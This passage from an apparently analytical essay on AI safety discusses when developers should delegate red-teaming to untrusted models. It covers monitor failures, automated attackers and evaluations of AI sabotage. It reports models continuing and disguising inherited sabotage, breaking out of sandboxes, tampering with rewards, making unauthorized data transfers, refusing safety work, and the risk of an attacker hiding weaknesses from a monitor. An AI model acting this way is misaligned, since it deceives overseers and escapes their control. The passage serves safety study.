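Instructions can't replace isolation and monitoring, however, and an attacker's reasoning is especially hard to monitor. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Such a monitor would have even more trouble with a red-teaming model, because the developer has asked for plans to mislead a target and get around its rules, so those plans can't serve as a warning sign.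 A monitor that checks which systems the attacker is contacting can apply a much clearer rule. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior in these incidents.

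## From research plans to practice: should adversarial work be handed over late?

Isolation and monitoring matter whether a developer hands over adversarial work early or late. Published plans for automating safety research contain surprisingly little about when to hand it over.

### What the plans said about order

OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research* in August 2022, six months after DeepMind described a language model that wrote attacks on a chatbot. The plan has three parts: training models on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other models, and training them to do alignment research. OpenAI hoped to hand over almost all of the intellectual work to models. Its researchers would increasingly review the models' work, which the company expected to be much easier than producing it.

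OpenAI worried that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous if it was poorly aligned. It did not rank kinds of research by danger. If its worry is correct, starting with harmless-looking research wouldn't help much, because the risk would come from using the model at all.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a four-year project to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. To check that researcher, OpenAI planned to automate the search for problematic behavior and for problems inside the model. SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that the company's earlier work in this area had included finding prompts that drew harmful output. OpenAI would then deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its techniques detected them. It called this step "adversarial testing", although the aim was not to find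 jailbreaks.

Automated attacks were therefore part of checking the new researcher, not a job it would take on later, so some adversarial work would come very early. But OpenAI did not specify which model would do the searching, so a weaker, better-understood model could have run the attacks while the new one was still being checked.

*Automation collapse* (Irving, Korbak and Hilton, 2024) sorts research plans by how much they automate. At the lowest level, people design a safety method and models fill in the details. At the next, a model invents the method and people check only how the resulting systems perform in experiments. At the level above that, people also check the model's reasoning. Irving, who had supervised DeepMind's 2022 attacks, and his coauthors argued that relying on experiments alone saves less scrutiny than it seems to, because people need good reason to think the experiments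 would expose an unsafe system, and finding that reason takes as much care as checking a method that people wrote.

They therefore recommend looking for a less automated version of any plan, since weaker models can start sooner and are less likely to be misaligned. In their example, a developer could build an attacker that rewrites situations until a defender misbehaves, rather than ask a powerful research agent to design honeypots, which are situations that tempt a model to misbehave. On this view, automated attack is one of the more modest options. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* likewise places Anthropic's auditing agents, which design evaluations and run red-teaming experiments, at the lowest level.

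Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) proposes automating research in an order based on how well people can check the results. Empirical research comes first because people can test it with experiments. Conceptual research, which people can judge mainly by thinking about it, comes later, once automated experiments have improved the methods for evaluating it. Developers can test the results of red-teaming, so much of it would come early in this order.

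Carlsmith also discusses an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that is close to the case for delay. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system working on alignment has to understand human psychology, game theory, computer security and adversarial situations, all of which would be useful to a hostile system. He compares this with using AI to make people more intelligent, which would mostly require biology but which he thinks would probably be fatal too. He objects to automating alignment research at all, so his argument doesn't imply that a developer should automate the rest of the field before red-teaming. Carlsmith accepts that the need to understand dangerous subjects counts against automating alignment research, but considers the added risk worthwhile.

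*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a plan in which agents write code, run experiments, design evaluations and do red-teaming, and developers confirm that the agents are not scheming. The same check applies to all four jobs.

None of these documents proposes handing over adversarial work later than other safety research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the companies' plans for accelerating safety research with AI "nebulous", which fairly describes what they contain about order. The case for delay therefore has to be argued without support from these documents.

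### Attacks came first, but by how much?

The dates suggest that developers did not wait to delegate adversarial work. Models were writing attacks in 2022, while the best-known examples of agents doing other safety research come from 2026. Anthropic lists A3, an agent for safety fine-tuning, among its posts for March 2026. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) records an alignment study with Claude agents in April.

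| Date | Adversarial work by models | Other safety research by models |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Gopher writes test questions | |
| August 2022 | | OpenAI's models help people find flaws in summaries |
| Late 2023 | PAIR and TAP revise failed jailbreaks | |
| March 2026 | Claude improves published attack algorithms | A3 works on safety fine-tuning |
| April 2026 | | Claude agents work on an alignment task |
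| July 2026 | OpenAI describes GPT-Red | |
| August 2026 | | Claude agents repair ten kinds of alignment failure |
| October 2026 | Anthropic reports that its automated attacker beat or tied the bug bounty | |

But Gopher did only a small part of the work, and OpenAI's models were doing similarly small jobs elsewhere in 2022. Model-written criticisms, for example, helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries on average. A fairer comparison is between agents for adversarial work and agents for other research that study earlier work, propose a method, test it and learn from the result. Both appear in the table in spring 2026. The four-year lead mostly reflects how easily a developer can separate writing attacks from the rest of the work.

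The August 2026 research also shows that the two columns are hard to keep apart. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each problem, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model.

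Several benchmarks measured each problem. If b is the original model's score on a benchmark, s is the repaired model's score and 1 is perfect, the share of the gap that a method closes is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed if it neglected one benchmark.

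The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also helped on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six experienced researchers averaged 20%. This comparison favors Claude, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and each run's result was the best of many attempts. Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

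This work was defensive, but it relied on existing attacks. The jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests in three ways, and the agents trained their targets to resist all of them. The main independent check came from Petri, an automated auditing tool that simulates adversarial conversations. A developer that automated repairs first and banned automated attacks would have to give up this check or pay people to do it by hand. The developer would also risk trusting fixed tests too much, a problem that *SEAS* exposed.

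In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The rule is an experiment, and it slows the use of each model to help build a stronger one. It doesn't delay red-teaming, so it could give testers two weeks to attack a new model before that model contributes to the next.

### Would the work build dangerous skill?

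One reason to delay is that training a model to attack makes it better at attacking. Earlier evidence suggests that this skill would help a model that already schemes more than it would cause a model to start scheming. The concern applies to training rather than prompting, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights.

Even for training, delay protects less than it might seem. Carlsmith points out that models have already been trained on ordinary internet text about computer security, game theory and psychology. To get the full benefit of keeping a model away from these subjects, a developer would have to remove them from its training data, a large departure from current training methods. Keeping the model out of attack training would still deny it practice, which made a large difference to GPT-Red.

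Whether a model can cheat to earn its training rewards may matter at least as much as what it is trained to do. In August 2026, Anthropic described training a model on 80 real training environments where it could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before that training, the model misbehaved less. A developer that postponed attack training but left such loopholes in ordinary coding tasks could still produce a dangerous model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red's weights separate from its products, which addresses the attack skill directly without requiring any delay.

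### Could the attacker withhold what it finds?

A developer can replay a reported attack to confirm that it works, but this doesn't reveal attacks that the attacker found and withheld. A clean result from an untrusted model is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from a trusted one.

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new safeguard has a serious weakness. An honest attacker would find and report it 90% of the time. If h is the initial chance of a weakness and m is the chance that the attacker reports nothing even though one exists, then the chance of a weakness after a clean report is

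h × m / (h × m + 1 − h)

With an honest attacker, m is 0.1 and the remaining risk after a clean report is 4.1%. If there is a 20% chance that the attacker is scheming and would hide any weakness it found, m rises to 0.28 and the remaining risk rises to 10.7%. A clean report still lowers the risk, but the remaining risk is more than twice as high as with an honest attacker.

The developer can recover most of the difference by adding a second attacker. If an older, trusted model finds the weakness 60% of the time, and its misses are independent of the first attacker's, two clean reports lower the risk to 4.6%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because two models from the same company may well overlook the same thing. People would help, since they try strategies that Anvil misses.

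A developer can also plant weaknesses and see whether the attacker reports them, although a scheming attacker that recognized the planted weaknesses could report those and hide the rest. Another option is to reward the attacker for every confirmed success, so that withholding one lowers its reward. Carlsmith discusses the hypothesis that models won't be able to underperform deliberately on tasks people can check. If the hypothesis holds, red-teaming should be one of the easier kinds of research to get from a reluctant model.

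The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested whether current models would do anything like this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used four models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models often refused the work, which is inconvenient but visible to the developer.

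UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from later in April 2026, covers 297 scenarios and four Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In each scenario, the model carried out a whole research task without human help. Some of the research threatened the model's own continued operation. Model judges and human reviewers found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused.

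In a further test, UK AISI had another model write the beginning of a sabotage attempt and then let the tested model take over. This could happen in practice when one agent inherits another's unfinished work.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When the inherited work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on with it, the model disguised what it was doing in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why the rates differ so much.

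These results make spontaneous sabotage by those four models seem unlikely, but they don't rule it out. If each scenario counted as one independent trial, finding no sabotage in 297 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. More seriously, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so a scheming model could have behaved well just for the test. The tests also looked at safety research in general and did not measure whether a red-teaming model reports everything it finds. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors could not reliably tell sabotaged safety research from honest work, so human review is not a dependable backstop either.

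### Would it learn where the defenses are weak?

An attacker that probes a safeguard for days learns in detail where it fails. A scheming model would gain little from knowing the gaps in the classifiers that keep customers from getting weapon instructions, because those classifiers do little to restrain the model itself. Knowing the gaps in a monitor that watches the developer's own agents would be more useful to it, because it could use them to avoid detection.

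The simplest answer is to fix each weakness quickly, so that the map of weaknesses goes out of date. The developer can also keep the records out of later training data and away from agents that do other work. That takes some care, since GPT-5.5 managed to read Claude's solutions in the *Claudini* experiments.

Fixes based on an attacker's reports cover only the weaknesses it reports. If the attacker withholds others, those are the gaps that the developer has missed. An attacker without lasting memory would still have to store the withheld findings somewhere that a later session could read, so monitors could look for those stored findings.

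### The case for an early handover

The best argument for handing over adversarial work early is that its successes are easy to check. Chen and colleagues consider their own research relatively safe to automate for a similar reason, since they test repairs against a benchmark rather than relying on a fallible person's judgment. A jailbreak that produces forbidden instructions is also hard to fake, provided the judge is reliable.

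Interpreting a successful attack can be much harder than confirming that it worked. Irving, Korbak and Hilton describe a model that is mostly aligned but vulnerable to jailbreaks. An attacker could search through many rewordings of a harmless prompt, find one that makes the model misbehave, and present this as a sign of hidden aims. The jailbreak would be real, but it would be poor evidence about what the model is trying to do. The ease of checking whether an attack worked is therefore a strong argument for automating the search for jailbreaks, but a weaker one for automating the search for scheming.

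Outside attackers also won't wait to automate their attacks, and they can use open models with the refusals removed, as Franco did. A developer that relies only on human testers may release a model without testing it against the kind of attack that will be used on it on its first day in public.

This supports using an attacker at least as strong as the ones outsiders have, but not necessarily the newest internal model, which outsiders don't have yet. A developer could attack with its previous model, whose behavior it knows better, and still match most outside attackers. The argument is also weak for internal monitors, which the public can't probe.

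Finally, developers need attacks to train defenses on. People can't supply enough variety, and stronger attackers have produced more resistant defenders. A weaker, trusted model can supply some of this data, but the extra caution would probably leave the developer with a less resistant product. That drawback deserves considerable weight, because harm from ordinary jailbreaks is a present risk, while scheming is still mostly a feared one.

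### Has practice already settled the matter?

OpenAI and Anthropic both run automated attackers, which shows that developers are not waiting to hand over adversarial work. Their practice is much weaker evidence that waiting is unnecessary, so it doesn't settle the debate over when to hand the work over.

Nobody seriously suspected Gopher of scheming, and in 2025 Carlsmith still thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. The proposal to delay concerns untrusted models, but most of the red-teaming record comes from models too weak to pose that problem. Years of red-teaming without a known betrayal are therefore weak evidence about how a model capable of one would behave.

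The record also covers prompted attackers far better than trained ones, because most automated attackers since 2022 have been prompted. A developer that grows uneasy about a prompted attacker can stop using it, but training leaves behind a stronger attacker whose weights someone could steal or reuse. A long history of prompting attackers is therefore not a precedent for training them.

Keeping a trained attacker separate, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, limits where its skill is available. If the same weights were put to general use, that skill would be present in every coding session and research project. Anthropic's Anvil raises a milder version of this problem. Claude gets no attack training there, but the developer must ensure that its reduced safeguards and its records don't carry over into other work.

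Attacks on a released model are also a poor guide to audits of a successor. When an automated attacker misses a jailbreak in a public product, an outsider will often find it, and the developer learns that its testing fell short. If an audit misses a hidden aim in an unreleased successor, there are no outside users to reveal the mistake.

Anthropic has begun using weaker models to repair stronger ones. It had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive, but the failures were already known and had existing benchmarks, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could find an aim that Opus 4.8 was hiding.

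### One developer, four jobs

Suppose a developer has three models. Customers have used the oldest for a year, and testers have found no sign of scheming in it. The second is much stronger, but the developer finished it two weeks ago and can't yet rule out scheming. The third, a successor, is still in training. The developer wants help with four jobs: writing test prompts, probing its safeguard classifiers, testing the security of its own network, and checking the successor for hidden aims.

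The company can have the new model write test prompts immediately. The model needs no special access for this, people can read what it writes, and it learns nothing about the company's defenses. If it holds back its best ideas, the older model and human testers will supply others.

Probing the classifiers can follow soon afterward, with more precautions. The developer runs the new model in isolation, with no attack training, and after each session saves the attacks and deletes the model's working files. The developer also plants known gaps in the classifiers and has the older model attack them too. If the new model reports eight of ten planted gaps and the older one reports five, the developer has some evidence, though not proof, that the new model is really trying. If the classifiers guarded against the developer's own agents instead of its customers, the developer would have good reason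 to start with the older model alone.

Network security work is more dangerous to delegate because a successful attack may be an escape. Security staff discovered the unauthorized actions in UK AISI's own testing when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. UK AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic thinks cyber evaluations are unusually likely to produce such behavior because they favor persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because evaluators run them thousands of times.

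Waiting is also risky, because an older, weaker attacker might fail to escape from the new model's sandbox even if the new model could leave it easily. Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. After the summer's incidents, it asked outside evaluators to have each model study the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

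The developer in the example could therefore split the job. The older model would test the working network, within written limits on which machines it may touch. The new model would attack only a disconnected copy of the sandbox, and the developer would fix the flaws it finds before giving it more freedom. This way, the developer would hand over a small part of the work early and the rest late.

Checking the successor for hidden aims should be the last task handed over. The most important result would be a finding that the successor has none, and that is the result a scheming auditor could most easily fake. Such an auditor might also want the successor to share its aims. No outside attacker will catch a false finding before release, and there is no set of known hidden aims for measuring how many the auditor misses. The developer could train successors with secret aims and hide them among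 the tests, much as OpenAI proposed in 2023, but a capable auditor might recognize the artificial cases.

People and the older model would therefore lead this audit. The new model could still suggest situations in which the successor might misbehave, for the developer to test itself. If one of these tests exposed sabotage, the evidence would be valid even though the new model had suggested the test. But if the new model found nothing, the developer could not treat that as evidence that the successor was safe.
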